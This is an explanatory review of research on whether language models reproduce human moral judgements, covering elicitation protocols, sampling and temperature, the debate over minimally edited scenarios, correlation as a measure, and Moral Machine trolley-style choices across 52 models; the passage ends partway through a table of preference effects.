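# Do language models simulate human moral judgement, and how consistent are they across scenarios and personas?

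## What it means to simulate a moral judgement, and how one is elicited

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to predict how a text continues by training on a vast amount of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people ask them moral questions, such as whether it was wrong to miss a sister's wedding or to read a partner's messages. Psychologists and social scientists also put moral questions to the models, to find out whether the answers could stand in for those of human participants, who take time and money to recruit. In both cases, the person gives the model a *scenario*, a short description of an act or situation, and gets back a *verdict*, which may be a rating, a choice between actions, or a label of blame. A *dilemma* is a scenario in which every option has a moral downside.

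Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, asked American adults and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to rate the act of cutting off a local elder's beard to shame him. The scale ran from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). The people's mean rating was −2.94 and the model's was −3.9. The researchers then changed one letter, so that "shame" became "shave". A separate group of people rated this version at 0.48, close to neutral, while the model rated it at −3.82.

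### Four kinds of likeness

Whether GPT-4o-mini "judges as people do" here depends on which of four things the phrase means.

The model and the people both condemn the act in its original wording. A model shows *agreement in averages* when its mean answers rise and fall across many scenarios as the human means do. The best-known evidence for human-like moral judgement is of this kind. Dillion and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5's ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with human ones.

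*Agreement in spread* asks for more: the model's answers must divide among the options in the proportions found among people. The human ratings of the beard scenario had a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the mean) of 1.8 for the shaming and 2.26 for the shaving. GPT-4o-mini's were 0.04 and 0.17. An invented example shows why the mean cannot reveal such a gap. Suppose ten people and ten runs of a model rate one act on the same scale:

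| | Ratings | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people | −4, −4, −4, −3, −2, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 | −1 | 2.6 |
| Ten model answers | −2, −1, −1, −1, −1, −1, −1, −1, −1, 0 | −1 | 0.4 |

The model would match the people perfectly if we compared only the means, even though four of the ten people find the act more ethical than not and the model never gives that answer.

GPT-4o-mini's spread came from ten repetitions of one request, while the human spread came from different people. The two are comparable only if the researcher intends the repetitions to represent a population, as some do. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), for instance, treats the share of 132 people who chose a rule-breaking action as the human counterpart of the probability that a model chooses it. This convention can be disputed. If 70% of a sample choose to break the rule, seven in ten people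 may be quite sure they should, or nearly everyone may be wavering, and a model's 70% doesn't distinguish these cases either.

A model can also reach the same verdict as people but explain differently why the act was good or bad. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, used a story about a physician who learns of a colleague's fraudulent billing and either keeps quiet or reports it. Five models ranked the physician's moral character across the versions of the story in the same order as two human samples. But they portrayed the whistleblower as more helpful, less self-interested and less hostile than people did, and in four of the five models hostile motives were less strongly linked to the judgement of character. This third sense of likeness covers *the reasons and the links between judgements*. An early paper on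 simulated survey samples, *Out of One, Many* (2022), proposed a similar criterion called "pattern correspondence", which requires that the relations among ideas, demographics and behaviour in a model's answers match those in human data.

A model can also give *the same response when the scenario changes*. Between the "shame" and "shave" versions of the beard item, the human mean moved by 3.4 points and GPT-4o-mini's by less than 0.1. Schröder and colleagues take such results as a sign that models generalise by similarity of wording rather than meaning. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024 and this is one item, so the example illustrates a way to fail more than it measures what current models do. It does show that a model can match the human mean on one scenario and be far from it on another with nearly the same wording.

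### What a model's answer is

For any text it receives, a language model computes a probability for every possible next *token* (a word or piece of a word). The software around it draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Schröder and colleagues compare this to rolling a die with billions of sides, on which likelier words occupy more sides. A moral verdict is one token or a short series of tokens drawn this way, not a stored answer that the question retrieves, so asking the same question again may produce a different verdict.

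A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens. Internally the model assigns each candidate a score. If a rating runs from 0 to 5 and z<sub>n</sub> is the score of digit n, the probability of that digit at temperature T is

p<sub>n</sub>(T) = exp(z<sub>n</sub>/T) / Σ<sub>m</sub> exp(z<sub>m</sub>/T),

where the sum runs over all six digits. Say that at T = 1 a model gives the rating 2 a probability of 0.6 and the rating 3 a probability of 0.4. At T = 0.5 the split becomes 0.69 to 0.31, and at T = 0.1 it is 0.98 to 0.02. The scores have not moved at all. So two studies of one model can report very different amounts of variety because of one setting. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, ran their main comparison at 0.1; Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models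 underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, sampled Anthropic's Claude models at 1.

Raising a model's temperature, which makes its sampling more random, may not make its answers as varied as people's. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, tested this with questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, which models answered in the role of respondents from twelve countries. In two models that Ziaei had trained further on survey answers, the spread at temperature 0 was 0.50 and 0.62 of the human standard deviation. Raising the temperature to 1 increased it only to 0.51 and 0.65, because the trained models put so much probability on one answer for each respondent that more random sampling made almost no difference. The questions were about values rather than dilemmas, but the mechanism does not depend on the topic.

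Much of the narrowing happens in *post-training*, the further training that turns a text predictor, or *base model*, into an assistant. Ziaei followed one family of models through this process. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B had 1.22 times the human spread, but after the first stage of post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions, it had 0.59 times the human spread.

Post-training reduces the variety of a model's answers and also makes them less like people's. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled records of psychological experiments with about 208,000 participants and measured how much probability models gave to each participant's responses. Post-trained models did worse than their base versions in almost every comparison. The effect was modest on average (a standardised difference of 0.11 for instruction-tuned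 models and 0.14 for reasoning models), but in Alibaba's Qwen family it grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5. The post-trained models' single most likely answer also matched people's answers less often, which greater certainty alone would not explain. Binz and colleagues also found that Centaur, a model with extra training on human responses, predicted people better on tasks it had not seen, so the loss depends on the goal of the post-training.

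How much a post-trained model's output varies depends on the role the model is playing. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured the randomness of five such models at each token and found that it was low mainly when the model was writing as the assistant, and significantly higher in the user's turns of the same conversations. Most moral questions are put to models in the format that elicits the assistant role.

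### The prompt of a simulated participant

Researchers usually make a model stand in for a participant by writing a prompt with three parts: a description of the person, the material to judge, and the question. The description is a *persona prompt*, an instruction to answer as someone such as a 60-year-old conservative nurse.

Wu and Shi's prompts are typical. Each opens with a persona whose age, gender and student status follow the distribution in a human sample. A scenario follows in which Dr Bauer learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services never provided, and either tells nobody or informs the clinic, the authorities or a newspaper. The prompt ends with a statement about Dr Bauer's motive, such as that he wanted to help others, and an instruction to answer with only a number from 1 to 6.

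Personas vary a lot in what they contain. Ziaei's are about sixty words long and cover religion, trust in strangers and attitude to tradition. Binz and colleagues presented the participant's details as an interview, question by question. Many studies use no persona. Schröder and colleagues, for example, gave the models the human participants' instructions, a few sample ratings and the scenarios, and so compared people with the models' default responses.

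The *elicitation protocol* is the set of choices about how to ask for a judgement, such as the instructions, the answer format, the order of verdict and explanation, and the number of samples. Small choices can matter. Costa and colleagues told models to give the number first and then their reasoning, which fixes the verdict before the model writes any explanation. They also sent each question in a separate request so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. What the question asks for matters too. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes someone who witnesses wrongdoing, varies how close the witness is to the wrongdoer, and asks separately what would be right, what people would do, and what the model would do. Someone who thinks it right to report a brother may still expect most people not to. A study therefore confuses two questions if it compares a model's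 answer about what is right with human participants' answers about what they would do.

### Ratings, choices, labels and free text

A rating records the degree of a judgement. It may place an act on a scale from unethical to ethical or, as in *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), record the respondent's preference on a seven-point scale from strongly preferring one option to strongly preferring the other. A forced choice records only which option the respondent picks.

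Much of the research gets its ratings from questionnaires written for people. The *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (MFQ) measures how much a person cares about harm, fairness, loyalty to the group, authority and purity. Fifteen of its 30 items ask how relevant some consideration is when the respondent decides whether something is right or wrong, and the other fifteen ask for agreement with a moral statement. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 5, and the score for each of the five foundations is the average of its items. *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues, 2023) put each item to models 50 times, kept the most common answer, and compared the resulting profiles with those of American and South Korean students and of anonymous internet users. Human answers used for comparison in this way are the *human reference*. The choice of sample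 matters because the same model can be close to one population and far from another.

The *BFI-44*, a version of the Big Five Inventory, is a personality test with 44 short items. Each item completes the phrase "I see myself as someone who…", and respondents rate their agreement on a five-point scale. Their answers produce scores for extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. The items don't call for moral judgements, but researchers give the test to the same models and personas that they test on moral questions, and the two sets of results can look quite different.

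Labels of blame come mostly from *r/AmItheAsshole*, a Reddit forum where users describe a conflict, often with family, friends or a flatmate, and ask who was in the wrong. Commenters reply with one of five abbreviations: YTA (the writer is to blame), NTA (the other party is), ESH (everybody is), NAH (nobody is) or INFO (the story leaves out something they need). The label on the highest-voted comment becomes the official verdict, while the full set of comments shows how divided the readers were. The forum gives researchers many human judgements of real conflicts, but less control over the data, because each story comes from one side only and the commenters are self-selected.

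Respondents can write anything in free text, so their answers have to be sorted afterwards. Wu and Shi had a model complete a sentence about why an employee in a whistleblowing story acted as he did, 100 times for each version of the story. A second language model then sorted these completions and the answers of 201 people into categories of motive, without labels showing which were which. For the human answers, its sorting correlated at 0.91 with the sorting done by the researchers who had collected them. Without such a check, an apparent difference between the people and the model might come from the sorting.

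### Samples or probabilities

One of the two ways researchers turn a model's distribution into data is to ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers. This works with any model, but it is laborious. Costa and colleagues needed 30,000 requests per model to ask 30 questions of 100 personas ten times each. The method is also coarse, because an answer with a probability of one in ten will be missing from ten samples about 35% of the time and from twenty samples about 12% of the time.

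The alternative is to read the probabilities directly. For Gemma 4, a Google model with public weights, Wu and Shi took the probability of each digit from 1 to 6 at the point where the answer would begin, rescaled the six probabilities to sum to one, and computed the weighted mean R = Σ k·p<sub>k</sub>. One pass through the model gives the whole distribution without generating any text. They excluded cases in which the six digits together had less than 20% of the probability, because the model was then unlikely to give a rating.

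The next token may not be the answer, because a chat model may open with a preamble or a refusal. The probabilities of the option letters then describe a reply that the model would never have written. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports that first-token probabilities do not match text answers in instruction-tuned models, and *Look at the Text* (2024) found that the written answers were generally more accurate on a standard knowledge test. But when Costa and colleagues instructed models to start with a digit and checked two small GPT models both ways, the results agreed well.

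Model providers often limit how a researcher can elicit a judgement. According to an error message that a user quotes in the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reasoning models do not support token probabilities. Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature the user sets, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*. With models like these, researchers can only sample repeatedly at the temperature the company has chosen.

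### MoralChoice and the model as survey respondent

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) developed much of this procedure in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, using a survey called MoralChoice. It has 1,367 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In 687 of them, one action is clearly preferable. For example, a driver can wait for a pedestrian or run the pedestrian over. The other 680 are ambiguous, such as one in which a terminally ill mother asks her child to help her die. Language models drafted most of the scenarios, and people reviewed them. For the clear cases, three annotators voted on whether one action was better.

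The researchers presented every scenario to 28 models in six wordings, using three templates with the actions in both orders. Depending on the template, the model was asked to choose between actions labelled A and B, repeat its preferred action word for word, or answer yes or no to whether it would prefer one action over the other. At temperature 1, they drew five samples per wording for clear scenarios and ten for ambiguous ones, then averaged across the six wordings to estimate the probability that a model chose a given action.

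In the clear cases most models chose the common-sense action. In the ambiguous ones most were uncertain, but a few large commercial models had clear preferences, typically dividing their answers about 80 to 20. Four of these, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed closely with one another, and Scherrer and colleagues suspected that training on human preferences was the reason. All 28 models are now several generations old, which dates the findings more than the design. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) reused the scenarios, and researchers still ask questions in several wordings. However, MoralChoice had no sample of human participants for its ambiguous cases, so it could measure how firm a model's choices were but not whether people would have split in the same way.

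### Three kinds of consistency

The survey's most useful distinction was between how certain a model is under one wording and how consistent its answers are across wordings. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios*, a later summary by Shi and Scherrer (2024), gives the example of a model that always picks whichever option comes first. Such a model gives the same answer every time if it is asked the same question a hundred times, but reverses its answer whenever the options are swapped. Averaged over the two orders, its answers split 50 to 50, which a careless reader could mistake for a human-like sensitivity to a hard dilemma.

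*Consistency under repetition*, or self-consistency, is how often a model gives the same verdict when asked the identical question again. It depends heavily on temperature, and near T = 0 it is almost automatic.

*Consistency under rewording* means that a model's verdict stays the same under changes that should not matter, such as reordering the options or substituting a synonym. Researchers often measure it by the *flip rate*, the share of verdicts that change when they alter the scenario or the protocol. A low flip rate is good only when the alteration leaves the moral facts unchanged. Replacing "shame" with "shave" hardly changed GPT-4o-mini's judgements, which was an error because the substitution changed the moral facts.

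*Consistency of principle* means applying the same principle across different scenarios. Someone who believes that a theft should be reported whoever commits it has to say so about a brother as well as a stranger. Testing this takes a second scenario, not just a repeated or rephrased version of the first, and a view about which differences are morally relevant. People are often inconsistent in this way, so a model that applied its principles perfectly would be less like them. Whether that is a flaw depends on whether the model is meant to give advice or to imitate a sample of people.

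With personas too, whether a verdict should change depends on the purpose of the prompt. If a researcher asks a model to answer as a conservative nurse of 60 and then as a left-wing student of 20, the verdicts ought to differ wherever such people differ. Researchers call the loss of those differences in a simulated population persona collapse. But if a user asks for advice about a lie and mentions being a nurse, the verdict shouldn't change for that reason alone. Even where a verdict should change, it can change by the wrong amount or in the wrong direction, which only a comparison with human responses can reveal. When Binz and colleagues added participants' real details to the prompt, including age, nationality and education, the models' predictions of those participants' responses hardly improved, with standardised effects between −0.02 and 0.02.

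## Average ratings compared with human averages

*Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) reports a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's moral ratings and average human ratings. The researchers took 464 scenarios with existing average human ratings from five published papers. The acts ranged from yelling at a server to saving someone from being hit by a car. GPT-3.5 rated each scenario from −4 (very immoral) to 4 (very moral), with 16 other scenarios included in the prompt as examples. The correlation is very high, since 1 would mean that the model's ratings and the human averages lay exactly on a rising straight line. In one of the five datasets, the researchers also compared the model with men, women and different age groups separately, and every correlation was above 0.93.

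For that dataset, Mickelberg and colleagues (2022, *Impression formation stimuli*) recruited 400 Americans, with an average age of 34, through the online platform Prolific to rate one-sentence descriptions of something "Person X" did.

Dillion and colleagues called their result "just one anecdote". They suspected that moral judgement might be an unusually easy case because it depends heavily on whether someone acts on purpose, damage follows and the victim is vulnerable, which a model can readily detect in a text. GPT-3.5 did worse where intuitions compete. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but the model did not, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. Dillion and colleagues proposed using models to try out ideas, pilot questions and check results after collecting human data. They also warned that any one model can stand in for only a single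 participant, since models approximate average judgements better than they capture variation. Kurt Gray, the psychologist who led the work, sounded bolder in Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023), where he wondered whether researchers would still need to ask people questions if GPT gave the same answers as they did.

### Thirty scenarios with a few words changed

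Schröder and colleagues, whose beard example appeared earlier, took 30 of these scenarios and wrote a second version of each, with nearly the same words but a different meaning. They randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the originals or the new versions, and had four models rate both. The instructions warned raters that some behaviours might seem bizarre and that the surprising words were not errors, and asked them to assume the behaviour had happened.

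These are some of the items, with the mean rating before and after the change:

| Original wording → new wording | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Closed the elevator door before an elderly neighbor → an elderly mosquito could get in | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Cut off a local elder's beard to shame → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigned to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
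| Took a shortcut → ran on the course in a marathon in order to win | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
| Set traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Broke → took the hand of a wounded combatant to gain information | −2.30 → −1.16 | −3.94 → −2.59 |
| Copied a classmate's exam answers → notes about the exam | −2.24 → −1.27 | −3.80 → −2.37 |

In the first four rows the model's rating hardly changes, and it rates running a marathon to win as slightly worse than cheating in one. In the last two rows its rating changes more than people's does. When "broke the hand" becomes "took the hand", the model's rating rises by 1.35 points and people's by 1.14, and the gap is in the same direction for the copied notes. Changing cats to rats also shifts the model's rating by 2.4 points, though it still rates the trapping as wrong.

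The four models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and Centaur, which is that same Llama model after further training on about ten million human responses from 160 psychological experiments. Their results over all 30 pairs were:

| | Correlation with people, original items | Correlation with people, new items | Correlation between own ratings of the two versions | Average change in rating |
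|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 1.25 |
| People | – | – | 0.54 | 2.20 |

The 0.54 in the bottom row is the correlation between people's ratings of the original items and other people's ratings of the new ones. A model that matched people perfectly on the originals, then gave each new item the same rating as its original, would therefore still get about 0.54 on the new items. GPT-4o-mini did no better than that, GPT-3.5 did a little worse, and Llama and Centaur did only somewhat better.

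Centaur's result is the most surprising of the four, because its makers presented it as able to simulate human behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. Its extra training had helped on the unfamiliar tasks that Binz and colleagues tried, but it made almost no difference here. Centaur scored close to the plain Llama model it came from on every measure in the table. A later study, summarised by Neuroscience News, found that Centaur's main weakness was failing to respond to the intent behind instructions, which is consistent with it missing the difference between a neighbour and a mosquito.

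GPT-4o-mini's answers also varied very little from one run to the next. The standard deviation of its ten ratings never exceeded 0.6, except on the original version of an item about giving one's coat to someone in the cold, where it was 2.47. The human standard deviations ranged from 1.01 to 2.93. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, found the same uniformity in an older model, GPT-3.5. They could not analyse six of the 14 psychological studies they tried to repeat, because different runs kept returning practically the same answer to questions on which people disagree. They called this the "correct answer" effect.

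### Similar wording or similar meaning

Schröder and colleagues had predicted this pattern from a general argument about machine learning. A trained model should do well on new inputs that resemble its training data. Because a language model receives its inputs as sequences of tokens, they argue that the relevant resemblance is between those sequences, not their meanings. "Wrongfully convicted" and "rightfully convicted" differ by only a few letters, so they expected a model that has learned how people respond to the first to give nearly the same response to the second. They think further training with human feedback does not remove the problem, because it also works on text.

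Similarity of wording does not explain the ratings on all 30 items, though. Four pairs account for about half of GPT-4o-mini's total movement, even though their edits are about as small as the ones that had no effect. Three of these pairs are in the last rows of the table above, and in the fourth a morgue employee either eats pizza off a dead body or removes the pizza from it. Llama's and Centaur's ratings moved more than half as far as people's on average, and after correction for multiple tests their correlations between old and new ratings did not differ significantly from the human one. However, a further test showed that their ratings changed in a different way from people's. So these models sometimes respond to meaning, but not always on the same items as people.

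The experiment shows that GPT-4o-mini often missed a change of meaning, but the cause remains unknown. The models may have rated the odd sentences as if they were misprints of ordinary ones. That would explain the mosquito item and perhaps the beard item. It can't explain the marathon item, since running a marathon to win isn't odd, and the pizza item is evidence against it, because there the model did respond to a bizarre sentence.

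People may also have missed some changes. They rated driving "an hour" out of one's way to help a friend at 3.14 and driving "a second" out of one's way at 3.01. Helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection, rather than across it, still got a favourable 1.76, with a standard deviation of 2.67. Some participants presumably read what they expected to read, which would make the human means for the new items a less exact benchmark than those for the originals.

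In October 2026 Schröder and colleagues retitled the paper *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as a Reflection of Human Cognition*. The 2025 title had flatly denied that the models simulate human psychology, and the text advised psychologists not to use them as participants. The new title implies that the models reflect human cognition within limits, and the results fit this weaker claim better. The drop in correlation ranged from 0.35 for Llama to 0.51 for GPT-3.5, which makes it hard to draw a single conclusion about all language models.

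### The reply of 2026

Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) replied in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* that many of Schröder's new items were a poor test because they made little sense to people. One item reads "Person X rescued a tree from an injured kitten." When participants rated how confusing each scenario was, the new items averaged 2.70 and the originals about 1.45. People also disagreed more about the new items.

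For a new experiment in the reply, the researchers took 72 of the scenarios from 2023 and wrote a coherent variant of each that changed how much harm or help the act caused, how vulnerable the victim was, or whether the agent acted intentionally. They collected ratings from 727 Americans, a sample representative by age, gender and ethnicity. Ratings from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen-3-32B correlated with human ratings at 0.97 to 0.98 on the old scenarios and 0.89 to 0.95 on the new ones. The average error in scale points was not significantly larger on the new scenarios. This is good evidence that models can track human judgements on unfamiliar scenarios, and it counts against any strong version of the argument from wording.

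It is not quite the same test, however. Schröder's pairs kept the wording as close as possible while the meaning changed, because that is where the two explanations come apart. Where the wording changes more along with the meaning, a model that goes by wording may follow people just as well. (Changes of wording that leave the meaning alone are a separate matter, which the new experiment did not test.)

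For Schröder's own items, the reply reports that the models' error was 1.08 points larger on the new versions than on the originals. Controlling for how confusing people found each item reduced the gap to 0.63, which was still significant. Also controlling for how much people disagreed reduced it to 0.44, which was not significant (95% confidence interval −0.21 to 1.08). With only 30 pairs, that result is compatible with no gap and with one as large as the original. The second control is debatable. As Dillion and colleagues acknowledge, people may disagree about an item because it is unclear or because they understand it and hold different views. The item with the widest spread of human ratings in the whole set, the campaign to release rightfully convicted prisoners, is easy to understand, but GPT-4o-mini got it badly wrong.

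The analysis averages over the four models, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5's own ratings reflected the mosquito. GPT-5, from August 2025, is the newest model in either experiment, so the results for the minimal edits may not hold for models in use by late 2026.

In the reply, Dillion and colleagues also address the lack of variety. They compared repeated sampling, with 500 requests per scenario, with asking the model how people's answers would be distributed. Repeated sampling was consistently among the weakest methods. Asking for the expected standard deviation, or for the share of people who would choose each rating, generally came closer to the real distribution, though the best method differed by model and Qwen often failed to produce usable shares. GPT-5's estimated standard deviations had a correlation of 0.53 with the actual ones. This is a real improvement, but the model is now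 forecasting people's answers, which it can do well even if its own answers look nothing like theirs.

### Piloting and replacement

Both camps accept some uses of the models in research. Schröder and colleagues recommend them for brainstorming, pilot testing and refining materials, a list close to the one Dillion and colleagues drew up in 2023. The camps disagree about whether a model's ratings can ever serve as a study's data.

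In *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*, Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2023) argued that models cannot stand in for people even if the averages match well. If a model gives a surprising answer to a new moral scenario for which no human data exist, the answer may reveal something about people, or the model may have reacted to some incidental feature of the prompt. The researcher can only find out by asking people. Surprising answers make a study worth doing, so the model is least useful for the most interesting studies. On the marathon item, for example, someone who had only GPT-4o-mini's −3.9 might conclude that people disapprove of competitiveness.

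Harding and colleagues also pointed out that moral opinion changes, sometimes quickly, while a model's training data cover a fixed period. They cited American attitudes towards gay and transgender people in the 2000s as an example. Researchers would therefore still need to check even a very accurate model against new human samples.

Later results weaken another of their arguments. They doubted that models would help to find questions that participants misunderstand, because a system built to process text won't share people's difficulties with it. But when Dillion and colleagues asked models to predict how confusing people would find each scenario, GPT-5's predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with people's own ratings, compared with 0.31 for GPT-3.5. This makes models more useful for screening a questionnaire before it goes to participants, and the researcher still collects the human data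 afterwards.

### Correlation as a measure

Most of the evidence so far consists of correlations, which can flatter a model. If x<sub>i</sub> is the human mean for scenario i, y<sub>i</sub> is the model's rating, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all scenarios, the correlation is

r = Σ(x<sub>i</sub> − x̄)(y<sub>i</sub> − ȳ) / √[Σ(x<sub>i</sub> − x̄)² · Σ(y<sub>i</sub> − ȳ)²].

The formula for the correlation r subtracts each rater's average and divides by each rater's spread, so r would still be 1 if a model rated every act exactly two points higher than humans did, or exactly doubled every human rating.

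The choice of scenarios matters even more. In Schröder's 30 original items, the human means were all either below −1.9 or above 2.3. Calculated from the published means, a rater who gave 4 to every act that people approved of and −4 to every act they condemned would have a correlation of 0.99 with people, the same as GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Centaur. So the models could reach near-perfect agreement on those items just by telling good acts from bad ones. The full set of 464 scenarios may be less polarised, but coarse sorting will always raise the correlation on a set that runs from assault to rescue.

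Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes an experiment in which Matthew Grizzard and his colleagues compared GPT-4o's and the original GPT-3.5's ratings of 60 situations with those of 940 people. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations, because the models rated bad acts as worse and good and neutral acts as better than people did. One model used only nine different scores and the other used 16, while the human means took 57 different values, so the models gave identical scores to situations that people saw as quite different.

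Correlation doesn't measure how far a model's ratings are from people's in scale points, so the two measures can rank models differently. In the 2026 reply, GPT-5 had the highest correlation, 0.97, but Qwen-3-32B's ratings were closer to people's, with a typical error of about 0.75 points against 1 point for GPT-5 (mean squared errors of 0.57 and 1.00). When the researchers split the human sample in half at random, the two halves' mean ratings differed by 0.23 points on average, so even Qwen-3-32B was some way from matching people's averages as closely as a second group of people would.

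Correlation can also make a model look worse than it is. Schröder's edits turned many clearly good or bad acts into neutral ones, and the standard deviation of the human means across items fell from about 2.9 to 1.3. Suppose a model's ratings equalled the human means plus random errors with a standard deviation of one point. Its correlation would be 0.95 on the original items and 0.79 on the new ones, even though its errors were no larger. The observed correlations on the new items, between 0.46 and 0.64, are well below 0.79, so the models did do worse, but part of the drop comes from the smaller spread of the human means.

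The same difficulty affects comparisons between studies. Dillion and colleagues also asked GPT-4.1 to predict average answers to 36 questions about family and gender roles in 32 countries, from a survey released after the model's training had ended. The correlation with the real national averages was 0.60, and the errors were largest for Japan and smallest for countries such as the United States and Italy. The model may have learned less about opinion on family life than about assault and rescue, or less about some countries than others. But opinion surveys also contain few questions on which nearly everyone agrees, so they offer few of the easy distinctions that help to produce a correlation of 0.95.

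## Forced choices about who is saved and who is sacrificed

When scenarios range from assault to rescue, a model can score well just by telling good acts from bad ones. That isn't enough when it must choose between two bad outcomes. Forced choices also let researchers control exactly how the two options differ and work out how much weight a respondent gives to each difference.

The largest study of this kind is the Moral Machine, an online experiment that Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018. In each scenario, a self-driving car cannot stop in time, and the respondent chooses between two outcomes, such as hitting the pedestrians ahead or swerving and killing the passengers. A program randomly varies the age, sex, number and social status of the people in the two groups. According to *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026), 2.3 million people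 from 233 countries made 39.61 million of these choices.

Someone who saves two young joggers instead of one old man may care about youth, fitness or numbers, and one choice doesn't show which. Because the program combines the attributes at random, the other differences cancel out over many choices, and the researcher can isolate the effect of a single attribute.

### The weight of one attribute

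The usual measure is the *average marginal component effect* (AMCE). For youth it is

AMCE = P(spared, if young) − P(spared, if old),

averaged over all combinations of the other attributes. Here is an invented set of 40 choices between a young pedestrian and an old one, only one of whom is crossing legally:

| Who is crossing legally | What the car must do to spare the young person | Young person spared | Old person spared |
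|---|---|---|---|
| Young person | Stay on course | 10 | 0 |
| Young person | Swerve | 9 | 1 |
| Old person | Stay on course | 7 | 3 |
| Old person | Swerve | 4 | 6 |

The young person survives 30 times out of 40 and the old person 10 times, so the AMCE of youth is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. In the same choices, the law-abiding pedestrian survives 10 + 9 + 3 + 6 = 28 times and the other one 12 times, so the AMCE of crossing legally is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. An AMCE of 0 means that the attribute made no difference on average, 1 means that respondents always spared the side with it, and a negative value means that they favoured the other side. In the Moral Machine, the worldwide AMCE for sparing the younger was 0.49, which means that respondents spared them in roughly three choices out of four.

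An AMCE of 0.50, like the 70% split in the earlier example, doesn't show whether people firmly disagree with each other or are each unsure.

### Fifty-two models at the wheel

The broadest application to language models is by bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*. They generated up to 50,000 scenarios per model (10,000 for many of the newer ones and 5,000 for OpenAI's o1, because of the cost) and told each of 52 models to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2". The models included versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Gemma, all at their default settings. From the answers they calculated nine AMCEs per model and measured how far these lay from the human ones:

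d = √Σ(a<sub>k</sub> − h<sub>k</sub>)²,

where a<sub>k</sub> is the model's AMCE for attribute k and h<sub>k</sub> is people's. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) has since used the same distance for models that reason at length before answering.

The January 2024 version of GPT-4 came closest to people, at a distance of 0.6. Llama models with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 0.7 to 0.8, GPT-4o 0.9 to 1.0, Claude 3 Opus 1.2, and two small Gemma 2 models 2.0. Choosing by coin flip would score about 1.1 or 1.2, based on the rounded human values, because all nine AMCEs would be zero. Claude 3 Opus was about as far from people as a coin, but it had strong preferences, and several were the opposite of people's. It favoured passengers over pedestrians, unfit people over fit ones and people of low status over those of high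 status.

Among the models with public weights, larger ones tended to be closer to people (a rank correlation of −0.54 between size and distance). But models of the same size could differ widely. The 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 had distances of 0.8 and 1.6, respectively. Several of the smallest models did no better than a coin flip would, so part of the trend may be due to larger models handling the task more competently.

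Updates did not reliably bring models closer to human judgements. Claude Sonnet improved from 1.2 to 0.9 between versions 3 and 3.5, while the smallest Gemma model went from 1.1 to 2.0 over two updates. The most striking change was in Gemini 1.5 Flash, where a routine update reversed the preference between pedestrians and passengers. The AMCE for pedestrians over passengers went from −0.7 in version 001 to 0.7 in version 002, so the share of choices in which pedestrians survived rose from about 15% to about 85%.

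### Moderate preferences pushed to extremes

Even where models agreed with people about whom to save, they often agreed too strongly. These are some of the AMCEs that bin Ahmad and Takemoto report:

| Preference | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | above 0.9 | 0.9 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.6–0.7 | above 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Law-abiding over law-breaking | 0.3–0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
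| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Fit over unfit | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

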